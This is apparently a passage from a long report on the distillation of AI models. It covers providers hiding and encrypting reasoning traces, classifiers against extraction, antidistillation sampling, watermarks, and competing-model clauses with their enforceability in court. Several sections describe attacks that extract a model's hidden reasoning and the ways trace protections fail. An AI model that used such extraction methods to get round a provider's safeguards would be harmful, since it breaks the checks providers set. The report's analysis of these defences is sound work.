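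This fits Interconnected's prediction and is some evidence that distillation had been saving Z.AI time. But it comes from a single anonymous source, who called better safeguards a partial cause of the delay, and large models are often late. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion weights, and it says a new design lets this model match ones with two to three trillion. If distillation were the core of Z.AI's strategy, as the US agencies say, the safeguards should have caused it more trouble than that.

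The same story suggests that computing power may be a tighter limit than access to Claude. New US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, and Z.AI's source thought the restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

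## Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation

Much of American companies' work to stop distillation in 2026 went into hiding reasoning traces. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and Anthropic's API does much the same with Claude. Customers pay for the tokens in the full trace, although they can't read it.

A reasoning trace is worth hiding because it makes much better training data than the answer alone. If a student model is trained only on the answer to a maths problem, such as 204, it has just a few tokens to learn from, which don't show how the teacher found the answer. If the trace runs to 5,000 tokens, the student has 5,000 predictions to correct, including the places where the teacher checked a step or gave up on an approach. The s1 project got its large gain from only 1,000 traces.

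Hiding the reasoning trace also protects more than hiding token probabilities does. A distiller can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but can't recover the hidden reasoning steps that way. The Frontier Model Forum considers distillation from reasoning traces one of the most urgent kinds to address.

### How much a full trace adds

OpenAI tested this on its own models and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the design and the scores. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra (released in September), worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, the first on the summaries that customers can see and the second on the full traces, and gave both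 a small amount of RL.

The tests were ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and other software, and a second security test called SEC-bench Pro. These are the scores, in per cent, when the students could use the most reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
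| ExploitBench | Before RL | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The full traces helped on both tests, and the advantage remained after RL. But when OpenAI limited the students to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, with 18.0 per cent against 13.6 per cent for the student trained on traces. A likely reason is that a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the traces limits how much ability a student can gain, and plans to repeat the test with other students and training methods.

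The table also suggests that the protection is limited, because a company that can afford RL can make up for much of what the summaries leave out. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after RL than the student trained on full traces did before RL. RL raised the summary-trained student's score by 12 points on ExploitBench and 29 on SEC-bench Pro. Before RL, the student trained on full traces was ahead by 6 and 12 points.

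Anthropic published no scores with its September accusations but gave some in October. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that student models trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The difference is real, but a score of 71.8 per cent does not suggest that distillation failed.

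An academic group is more pessimistic about hiding traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that data easily available from current APIs could improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces would. OpenAI's students, by contrast, were still 8 to 10 points apart after RL. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI used only a little RL and tested security work, where a long trace may contain more that a student couldn't discover by itself.

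### How the protections work

Showing only a summary is the simplest protection, but the provider can't discard the full trace. A model working on a long task often stops to use a tool, such as a program that runs code, and continues when the result comes back. Without its earlier reasoning, it would have to start thinking again. The customer's software usually stores the conversation and sends it back with each request.

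Providers therefore encrypt the reasoning before sending it. The customer's computer holds a block of random-looking characters, and only the provider has the key. When the block comes back with the next request, the provider decrypts it and gives it to the model.

Outsiders got round some of these protections in 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic then tightened the rules on how customers can use the encrypted blocks. Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, describes two checks that apply from Claude Fable 5.1 onwards:

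- **Which model is reading.** Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1. If the model can't read a block, the API leaves it out.
- **What came before.** The instructions, the list of tools and the messages before the block must be the same as when the model wrote it. If the customer has changed any of them, that block and all later ones become invalid. The customer can choose whether the API then drops the blocks or returns an error.

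The first check covers every account, but the second is on by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, so older customers had more time to adapt. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model that Anthropic released in September, also ties reasoning to the account that produced it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved for*). OpenAI has similar rules for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Its API discards the reasoning that followed a message if the customer later edits that message, and older models with weaker protection can't read the reasoning of newer ones.

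Both companies also use classifiers, which are models that sort requests or replies into acceptable and suspicious. One OpenAI classifier checks customers' requests for attempts to extract the reasoning, and another checks the model's output, including anything it passes to outside tools, for leaked reasoning. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse such requests but still explain its answers when people ask in the ordinary way. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages and runs on all its main commercial models.

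The remaining protections apply to accounts rather than single requests. In February Anthropic said it had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often used these to set up false accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and share what they find with other AI companies. Since 20 November, anyone who wants to run a service that connects third parties directly to OpenAI's models has needed the company's approval. Businesses that only build a GPT model into a feature of their own app don't need approval.

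### What the reported reductions measure

OpenAI tested its protections by having six other models try to extract the hidden reasoning. The attacking models had only the information an outside customer would have, and could adapt their approach to the replies. Their average success rate at extracting the reasoning behind an earlier question fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For the question the model was currently answering, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

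OpenAI took these measurements itself. Both the model and the protections changed between the two tests, so the results don't show which protection had the most effect. OpenAI has started adding some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra. A test of the old model with the new protections would be more informative.

At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, it would take about half a million attempts to collect 1,000 traces, the number that s1 used. Alibaba's alleged campaign sent Claude about 1.6 million requests a day, though the comparison is rough because an attempt in OpenAI's test could take several messages. Blocking individual requests is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the company also closes the accounts behind them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose a lot over the summer.

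Anthropic's figure instead measures how much data distillers harvest. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, said that "early evidence" pointed to a reduction of around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the more exact version, that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

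OpenAI's figure comes from a test in which it knew about every attempt, while Anthropic's is an estimate of what real distillers got. Anthropic's figure is closer to what people want to know, but it is much harder to measure because Anthropic can only count extraction that it recognises. If some distillers switched to a method that Anthropic hasn't noticed, its count would fall even though they were collecting as much as before.

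Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the estimate covers only Anthropic's own platform, though customers can also buy access to Claude through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet made a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the full set of protections, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last.

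The estimate also leaves out distillation that doesn't need the traces, such as training on Claude's ordinary answers or using Claude as a grader, so a 99 per cent fall in extracted reasoning would not mean that distillation of Claude had fallen by 99 per cent.

### Altering the text so that it teaches less

A provider could instead show the reasoning in a form that is useful to read but bad to train on. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers. Academic researchers have published several ways of trying this.

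Antidistillation sampling, the method of Savani and colleagues, changes how the software picks each token. Normally it samples from the teacher's probabilities. Here it samples from

softmax( log p(x)/τ + λΔ(x) )

where x is a possible next token, p(x) is the teacher's probability for it, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the protection. Δ(x) estimates how much a student would be harmed by training on that token. If λ is zero, the teacher writes as usual.

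The provider doesn't know which student somebody might train, so it estimates the harm on a small model of its own, the proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ its loss on a set of problems. One step of SFT on token x moves the weights in the direction that makes x more likely, and Δ(x) is the rate at which that step would raise the loss:

Δ(x) = ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇ log p(x; θ)

Calculating this separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. But there is a shortcut, which is to make a slightly worse copy of the proxy by moving its weights a small distance ε in the direction that raises its loss, and then compare the two:

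Δ(x) ≈ [log p(x; θ + ε∇ℓ) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

A token gets a bonus if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the original proxy does. The provider can make the worse copy in advance, so for each new token it only has to run the two small models alongside the teacher.

This can make the teacher give more wrong answers. Suppose the teacher is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra a probability of 0.9, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. If, at temperature 1, λΔ is 1 for Sydney and 0 for the others, Sydney's probability rises to 0.19 and Canberra's falls to 0.79. The loss of accuracy can be smaller in a long trace, because at many points several tokens would do equally well and the software can pick the least instructive one without affecting the final answer.

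In a talk about the method, one of the researchers described a setting at which the teacher still solved 80 per cent of the problems, while the student's accuracy fell from 62 per cent to about 45. Simply raising the teacher's temperature also lowers the teacher's accuracy somewhat, but it hardly affects the student.

Most of the altered text looked reasonable, but some of it was odd. For example, problems about schoolchildren's money contained unrelated computer codes. A distiller who saw that would know somebody had altered the trace, and a paying customer might wonder what else was wrong with it.

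In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher reason normally, then rewrite its reasoning trace. They tried both using gradients to choose the changes and instructing a language model to rewrite the text. The second, simpler method strongly reduced what students learned while keeping the answers correct and the text coherent, so it avoids the worst problem with antidistillation sampling. But the customer reads an edited version of the reasoning, as with a summary.

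All these results depend on what the student's developer does with the text. *The Distillation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, treats the problem as a contest between a teacher that has to remain useful and a student that adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. It reports that students that adapt do much better than those that train on everything as it comes, so a protection tested only on the second kind will look more effective than it is. The paper also proposes a protection that needs less computation, which combines the teacher's predictions with those of a stand-in student as the teacher writes.

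Javaheri and colleagues make a similar criticism of tests that stop right after distillation. Some protections that looked effective at that point failed once the student had further RL. This would be expected, since RL needs only occasional successes to improve a model, and spoiled traces can make those successes frequent enough even if they teach the student little. For example, if the traces raise a student's chance of solving a problem from one in a thousand to one in twenty, the share of 16-answer groups with at least one right answer rises from under 2 per cent to 56 per cent.

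They conclude that a protection probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct the approximate reasoning. This applies to summaries as well as altered traces, because a useful summary has to contain some of the reasoning. They think protections that analyze large batches of requests could work better. OpenAI and Anthropic do something similar when they search for groups of related accounts.

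### Watermarks and fingerprints

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still want to prove it afterwards. A watermark is a pattern that the provider deliberately puts into its model's text, in the hope that any student trained on the text will reproduce it. A fingerprint in this sense is a trait the teacher already had, such as a habit of introducing itself as Claude. (Anthropic also uses "behavioral fingerprinting" for recognising suspicious traffic, which is a different thing.)

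Providers detect a watermark with a statistical test. Suppose a student model trained on the marked text uses an unusual phrase in 10 per cent of its answers, and other models use it in 1 per cent. The provider asks a suspected model 100 questions and classes it as a student if the phrase appears in at least six answers. This test will identify about 94 per cent of students and wrongly flag an unrelated model about once in 2,000 tests. Asking more questions would reduce both kinds of error.

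Ma and colleagues also used their rewriting method to embed watermarks, and report reliable detection without false alarms. This is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many models not trained on the watermarked text they tested. As a rule of thumb, if 100 such tests produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. That could be too high for publicly accusing a company, even if it is acceptable for deciding whom to investigate.

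The calculation also assumes that an innocent developer's model wasn't trained on watermarked text, which may be false. Watermarked answers would spread across the web, as the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's pretraining data did, so a model could pick up the watermark without its developer ever sending the provider a request. A positive test is good evidence that a model was trained on the provider's text, directly or through another student model, but it can't establish who collected the text or whether they had permission.

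### Who else bears the cost

Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. A developer who sends a million requests a day could still have almost 1,000 wrongly blocked. The share of blocked requests that are legitimate also depends on how rare real extraction attempts are. If one request in a thousand were an attempt, and the classifier caught all of them, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would mean that about half of the blocked requests were legitimate.

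Radar Digital reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that it blocks before Claude responds. 许 explains that the charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive and applies only where the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. Anthropic admits that it also affects legitimate users. It might have been fairer to refund customers who could show that the classifier had made a mistake. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's November post doesn't give a rate for wrongly blocked requests.

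The limits on editing conversations affect many more developers. Long conversations are expensive, so developers often shorten them by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool output. With GPT-6.2, the API then discards the reasoning that came after the edit. The model has to think again, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of a conversation rather than change earlier messages, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations that keeps the later reasoning. This is workable, but it ties developers more closely to OpenAI.

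Anthropic's general reply is that protecting its models costs it money too. It says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away distillers, whose traffic came to trillions of tokens. Distillers pay for access and protection is expensive, so a provider concerned only with next quarter's earnings would not stop them. Anthropic wants other companies to add protections too, because distillers can otherwise switch to a model that is easier to copy.

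People who run AI agents have a different complaint. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning isn't completely reliable, but says it often gives the first sign of trouble and can let users stop an agent before it does something destructive.

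A summary helps with this only if it includes the warning signs. In the blog post *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, patrick (2026) describes opening the logs that Anthropic's programming tool keeps on the user's computer and finding a 600-character string with no readable text where the reasoning should have been. The user can record what the agent received, wrote and did, but not the reasoning behind it, which is a problem for anyone who has promised a client an audit trail. According to the blogger, customers can get the full reasoning through an enterprise agreement with Anthropic, so a large company may be able to inspect it while someone with an ordinary account can't.

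Encryption can also keep users from noticing what they are revealing. Constantin reports that in August researchers decoded 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning from 6,708 public logs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The blocks contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords that the people who published the logs could not have found by reading the visible text.

Academic researchers lose data too. The s1 team built its dataset from Gemini's reasoning, but a group that wanted to do the same with Claude or GPT today would have to use summaries or negotiate for access. The loss is probably more serious for people who study whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it does, because a summary can leave out the mismatch they are looking for. Researchers who only need training data have good substitutes, such as the open-weight QwQ-32B, whose full traces anyone can generate on their own computers.

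## Terms of use that forbid building competing models

Customers can save a model's answers and train on them even if the provider hides the model's reasoning, so providers rely mainly on contracts to prevent this. The terms that customers accept when they open an account with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI all forbid using the service to build competing models. These competing-model clauses are similar, but small differences in wording determine whether a company may, for example, train an email sorter on a chatbot's answers.

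### What each company forbids

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its API, forbid customers to access the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists 17 June 2025 as the effective date on its page *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. The rule concerns access to Claude, not the text that Claude writes. It also covers competing products that contain no new model. Customers may not help anyone else do these things either.

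OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, forbid individuals to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same rule. Businesses and API customers sign a separate agreement. Its May 2025 version barred them from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's "products and services", with two exceptions. They could train models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell them, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. OpenAI has since replaced that version with one dated 1 January 2026, which ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows was still current in October. A business that relies on either exception should check that its contract still includes it.

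The April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids customers to "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services", and gives the Gemini API and Google AI Studio as examples of those services. Google separately forbids attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models. ConductAtlas' 2026 summary, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, still lists both prohibitions.

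xAI, which makes Grok, is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, and its rule is the strictest. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the business terms updated on 27 October, customers may not use output to "train any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless their order form allows it. The new model doesn't have to compete with anything. A separate acceptable use policy, which SpaceXSI (2026) brought into effect on 14 August, applies to consumers as well. It forbids using the service or its output to develop "machine learning models or any products or services that compete with SpaceXSI", directly or indirectly, and it also forbids "distilling" outputs. The grammar leaves open whether "that compete" describes the machine learning models or only the products and services.

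None of these rules mentions grading or data cleaning, but most use broad verbs such as "build" and "develop". A developer who has Claude score a rival model's attempts is accessing Claude to build the rival. If ChatGPT does the scoring, the score is output that the developer is using to develop a model. SpaceXSI's business terms are less clear because they use the narrower verb "train", which easily covers using a score as a reward. But if Grok only marks human-written examples for deletion, the new model never trains on anything Grok wrote, though the use policy would probably still apply.

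| Terms | What the customer may not use | What the customer may not make | Grading and cleaning data for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | The service | Any competing product or service | Covered |
| OpenAI, individuals | Output | Models that compete with OpenAI | Covered |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Output | Models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions | Covered |
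| Google, Gemini API | The service | Models that compete with its services | Covered |
| SpaceXSI, business | Output | Any AI system, unless the order form allows it | Grading covered, cleaning unclear |
| SpaceXSI, use policy | The service and output | Competing models, products or services | Covered |

The definition of output also matters for on-policy distillation, where the teacher supplies only token probabilities. SpaceXSI counts any "material" that its service produces in response to an input as output, but excludes "system metadata". Token probabilities could arguably count as either. OpenAI's definition has no such exclusion, so it probably covers token probabilities.

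### What counts as competing

None of the four companies defines "compete", and what counts as competing can change as a company adds products. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include provisions for ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Financial Services and a website builder. A start-up that trained a model for financial analysts on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 could have argued that OpenAI sold no similar product, but that argument would be harder to make now.

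It is also unclear whether these terms cover models that a company uses only internally. Suppose an insurer pays for an API for a year, then trains its own small model on the answers and stops paying. The provider loses a customer, but the insurer isn't selling anything that competes with the provider's products, so the more natural reading seems to be that its model isn't a competing one. A provider could still argue that the rule should prevent customers from replacing its service this way.

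The agreements also leave unclear how long the rules last. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lists the sections that continue after the contract ends, and the section with the competing-model clause isn't on the list. A former customer that saved the model's answers could therefore argue that it may now train on them. Anthropic keeps in force any term that must survive "to fulfill its essential purpose", which could include its competing-model clause. But that clause covers accessing Claude for the purpose of building a rival. A company that used Claude to run an app, and decided two years later to train a model on the old answers, could argue that it never accessed Claude for that purpose.

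### Five uses

A company that sells an app for summarising documents and sends each document to a model through an API is using the model for inference. Nobody is developing a model, so OpenAI's and Google's rules don't apply. Anthropic and SpaceXSI also restrict competing products, and their chatbots can summarise documents too. However, Anthropic expressly lets customers use Claude to power their own products, and SpaceXSI lets them build Grok into theirs. These permissions would cover almost no products if an app counted as competing whenever a chatbot could do the same job, so the app is almost certainly allowed. A business that simply passes requests on to Claude would need Anthropic's approval, because Anthropic forbids reselling its service without it.

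Suppose the company has the model label 5,000 customer emails as complaints, orders or questions, and fine-tunes a small classifier on the labels. SpaceXSI's business terms forbid this unless the order form allows it. OpenAI's exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data" covers this unless the company sells the classifier. The company would then have to argue that an email sorter doesn't compete with OpenAI. It would need the same argument with Anthropic or Google, and would probably win. None of the clauses sets a minimum number of outputs, so using only 5,000 labels doesn't exempt the company.

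(An individual who collected the labels through ChatGPT with a script would have another problem. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically", whatever the person does with it.)

All four companies forbid using their API models as graders in RL to train a competing chatbot. The Frontier Model Forum is mainly concerned with people who get a grader to explain its whole method of assessment, "rather than simply receiving a score". CNAS takes a broader view that includes any use of a stronger model's grades to shape another model's training. The companies' contracts are closer to CNAS's view, because they apply even when the grader returns only a score.

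Testing is harder to classify. If a developer asks Claude to grade a finished model and then publishes the result, the grades aren't used to train anything. But if the developer asks Claude to grade ten trial versions and then releases the best one, Claude has helped choose the product, and the word "build" could cover that.

The fourth use is training on answers that somebody else published. Gudibande and colleagues did this in 2023 with conversations ChatGPT users had shared online. A contract binds only its parties, so a developer who never agreed to OpenAI's terms can't break them by downloading published answers.

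Most AI developers probably have an OpenAI account, but that may not matter, because the rule, read literally, doesn't cover ChatGPT answers that somebody else published. OpenAI defines "Output" as what its service produces from the input of the customer and the customer's own users, and its business agreement adds that responses generated for other users "are not considered Customer's Output". Anthropic's and Google's clauses don't cover this case either, because the developer never uses their services.

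The person who published the answers may face more legal risk. Anthropic forbids its customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competitor, and SpaceXSI forbids its customers to let third parties train on output. Selling a million conversations with Claude to a rival developer probably counts as supporting a competitor, though posting one interesting conversation hardly does. The buyer could also face a claim for inducing a breach of contract if it knew about the terms and meant the seller to break them. Anthropic alleges roughly this about SenseTime and its data vendors, but it would still have to prove what SenseTime knew.

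Finally, an engineer at a rival company might ask an AI assistant to write the code for a training run. The wording quite clearly covers this, even though it isn't distillation. The code is output that the engineer is using to develop a competing model, and under the terms for Claude or Gemini, the engineer is using the service to develop one. Taken literally, the same rules would also cover a spreadsheet formula for the training budget. A court seems unlikely to go that far, but the contracts don't set a limit.

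Oddly, the clauses clearly forbid some kinds of help that transfer none of a model's abilities, yet they allow a third party to train on a million of the model's published answers.

### Models that developers may distil

Some companies allow distillation, and a few encourage it. The second exception in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement covers the company's recipe for distilling its larger models into its smaller ones. That exception is becoming less useful as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, and it never allowed customers to train a competing model that they could take elsewhere.

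DeepSeek's permission is much broader. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil it to train their own models. Developers who do so don't have to stay on DeepSeek's service or avoid competing with it.

Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using Llama's output to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta began to allow this, on the condition that anyone who distributes the resulting model puts "Llama" at the beginning of its name. One of DeepSeek's student models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, has "Llama" in its name but not at the beginning.

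OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one API, lets them filter for models whose authors allow distillation. This helps developers who want to follow the rules, because licences change and reading dozens of them is slow.

A developer's permission covers only its own model, however. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can freely distil the result. If Anthropic's accusations are right, a start-up that trains on the answers of a permissively licensed Chinese model may be learning partly from Claude. The start-up hasn't accessed Claude and has no agreement with Anthropic about those answers, so Anthropic's clause wouldn't stop it.

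### Whether courts would enforce the clauses

US courts usually treat clicking "I agree" as accepting a contract. The dispute is over whether they should enforce a promise not to build competing models.

Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that courts often shouldn't enforce terms that forbid building competing models. A software licence is powerful because it rests on copyright, which anyone who copies the program without permission infringes, whether or not they signed anything. Henderson and Lemley think copyright largely doesn't protect model weights and outputs, so AI companies may have nothing to license. The companies would then have to rely on the customer's promise, which is much weaker protection. Henderson and Lemley see only limited help in the laws against computer hacking and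 breaking copy protection, and they expect courts to be less willing to enforce rules against competition than rules against harmful uses.

The companies' own contracts support part of this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all give ownership of outputs to the customer. OpenAI transfers its rights "if any", which acknowledges that there may be none. It would find it difficult to sue a customer for infringing rights it had given to that customer. Anthropic, however, makes its transfer "subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". It could therefore argue that a distiller who broke the terms never received the rights, but this helps only if the rights existed.

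Copyright law can also make the contract unenforceable. The US Copyright Act overrides (or "pre-empts") state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contracts depend on state law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone database, although the listings had no copyright protection. It reasoned that the rights created by a contract are not equivalent to copyright, because they affect only the people who make the contract, while copyright applies to everyone.

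Other courts have been less willing to enforce such terms. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by a website whose song lyrics had allegedly appeared in Google's search results. The website didn't own the lyrics, and the judges thought its claim was really about copying. In 2024 a federal judge in California threw out claims by X, formerly Twitter, over the copying of public posts. He objected that X was trying to create what amounted to a private copyright system to control material that belonged to its users.

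The comparison is awkward for AI companies, which also say that their users own the material. But anyone could read the posts on X, whereas an API sends its answers only to customers who have accepted the terms. A promise not to build a competitor also isn't quite the same as a promise not to copy.

For this reason Anthropic's and Google's clauses may be easier to defend than OpenAI's. They restrict what customers may do with a computer service, which copyright law doesn't normally regulate. OpenAI's clause restricts what customers may do with text they have already received, which looks more like copyright. However, Anthropic's and Google's clauses don't cover anyone who obtained the answers without using the service.

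A second objection comes from competition law. California law, which governs most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts outside Europe, voids agreements that restrain anyone from carrying on a lawful business. That rule is nearly absolute between employers and employees. But the state's supreme court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that restraints between businesses are valid if they are reasonable, which courts judge by weighing their effect on competition. European customers contract under Irish law, and EU competition law also applies to them.

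Someone challenging these terms could argue that a few companies sell the best models, that all of them forbid customers to compete, and that a developer who needs such a model has no alternative. The growing range of permissively licensed models weakens this argument. Anthropic replies that a customer who trains a rival on Claude's answers is using Anthropic's investment against it, and that businesses generally don't let customers use a service to undermine it. That is a reasonable defence of a ban on training a rival chatbot, but a weaker defence of a ban on all competing products. It is hard to see how it could justify SpaceXSI's ban on training a model that doesn't compete with anything.

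Another complaint is that the terms are unfair to individuals. OpenAI may train on what they write unless they opt out, but they may not train a competing model on ChatGPT's answers. With businesses, both sides accept limits. Anthropic promises not to train on their conversations, OpenAI does so only with their explicit agreement, and SpaceXSI generally promises not to, subject to their settings. The unequal treatment of individuals would probably not make the contract invalid, but it makes the free-riding argument less attractive.

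### What a provider could win

Even if a clause is valid, the damages for breaching it may be small. Anthropic's contract limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits. If a developer paid $2 million for Claude in that period and used the answers to build a product that took $50 million of Anthropic's business, Anthropic could recover at most $2 million for the breach.

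OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects the company better. The agreement also has a 12-month limit, but the limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, and a customer who breaks the section containing the competing-model clause can owe lost profits. A developer who deliberately distilled GPT could therefore face a much larger claim than one who distilled Claude. Anthropic might avoid its own limit if the developer committed fraud, for example by using false identities, because California law doesn't let people limit their liability for fraud.

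OpenAI would still have to prove how much it lost. Without the rival's training records, experts could offer mostly estimates, and published results on distillation vary so widely that each side could find some to support its case.

A court order might be more useful to the provider than money. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration, but both can still ask a court for an injunction to stop someone from misusing the service. It is much less certain that a court would order a company to delete a model because part of its training data came from a breach of contract. The provider would also have to find the right defendant. If a reseller opened the account under a false name, the reseller is the party to the contract, and the developer that got the answers may be in another country.

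Claims based on how a developer collected the answers may be stronger than claims under the competing-model clause. OpenAI's business agreement forbids buying and selling API keys, getting around limits and safeguards, giving access outside supported countries, and "model extraction or stealing attacks". A provider could rely on these rules without proving that two products compete. In 2022 a federal court in California enforced a similar rule when it found that hiQ Labs had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

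Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that no AI developer had tried to enforce its terms with a claim for money or an injunction. The lack of lawsuits fits their view that the clauses are weak, but it isn't strong evidence for it. A company may choose not to sue because it doesn't want to test a useful threat in court or reveal how it detects distillation. Arbitration is also private, so outsiders might not hear about a case.

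### Closing accounts

A provider can stop serving a customer without going to court. Anthropic may suspend an account when it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken the rules, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. It can also end the contract for no reason with 30 days' notice. SpaceXSI may block individual answers without warning, but before a full suspension it normally gives the customer at least two business days to fix the problem. OpenAI lets individuals appeal if they think it has closed their account by mistake.

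Closing accounts is the enforcement that matters in practice. It costs the provider little, and the provider can act on evidence that wouldn't convince a court. The main objection to acting on such evidence is that an honest customer can lose a service its business depends on before anyone else has reviewed it. Closing accounts may also do little against a determined distiller with thousands of false accounts, who can quickly replace any that are closed.

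Providers also see less of what customers do when those customers reach a model through a cloud company. CNAS notes that Amazon Web Services promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the companies that make the models. Businesses have good reason to want that promise, but it may leave Anthropic unable to check whether someone using Claude through Amazon is training a competing model.

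Developers outside China also distill other companies' models. Stanford's Alpaca and s1 were trained on the outputs of closed American models, and Alpaca's developers limited it to non-commercial use partly because of OpenAI's terms. Zyphra has also distilled other companies' models, but it may not have broken any terms, since many models can be distilled without restriction. Henderson and Lemley describe violations of AI companies' terms as regular and repeated.

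American providers have enforced the rules against each other too. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's API. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had violated Anthropic's terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was industry standard and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

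## Thomson Reuters v. Ross and whether model outputs are anyone's property

If a model's answers were its provider's property, the provider could sue even a developer that had never accepted its terms, such as one that bought saved conversations from a data vendor. The closest decided US case is about a pre-ChatGPT legal search engine that a start-up trained on material from the company it hoped to replace.

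### How Ross trained its search engine

Lawyers use Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's database, to find court decisions. Nobody owns the decisions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of each decision's points of law. Clicking a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises.

Ross Intelligence built a search engine that took questions in plain language and returned passages from about ten million court decisions, without writing any text of its own. Ross first tried to license Westlaw's content for training, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025).

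Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to produce training data. In the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) says that LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each had a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes because this was "an easy way" to frame them.

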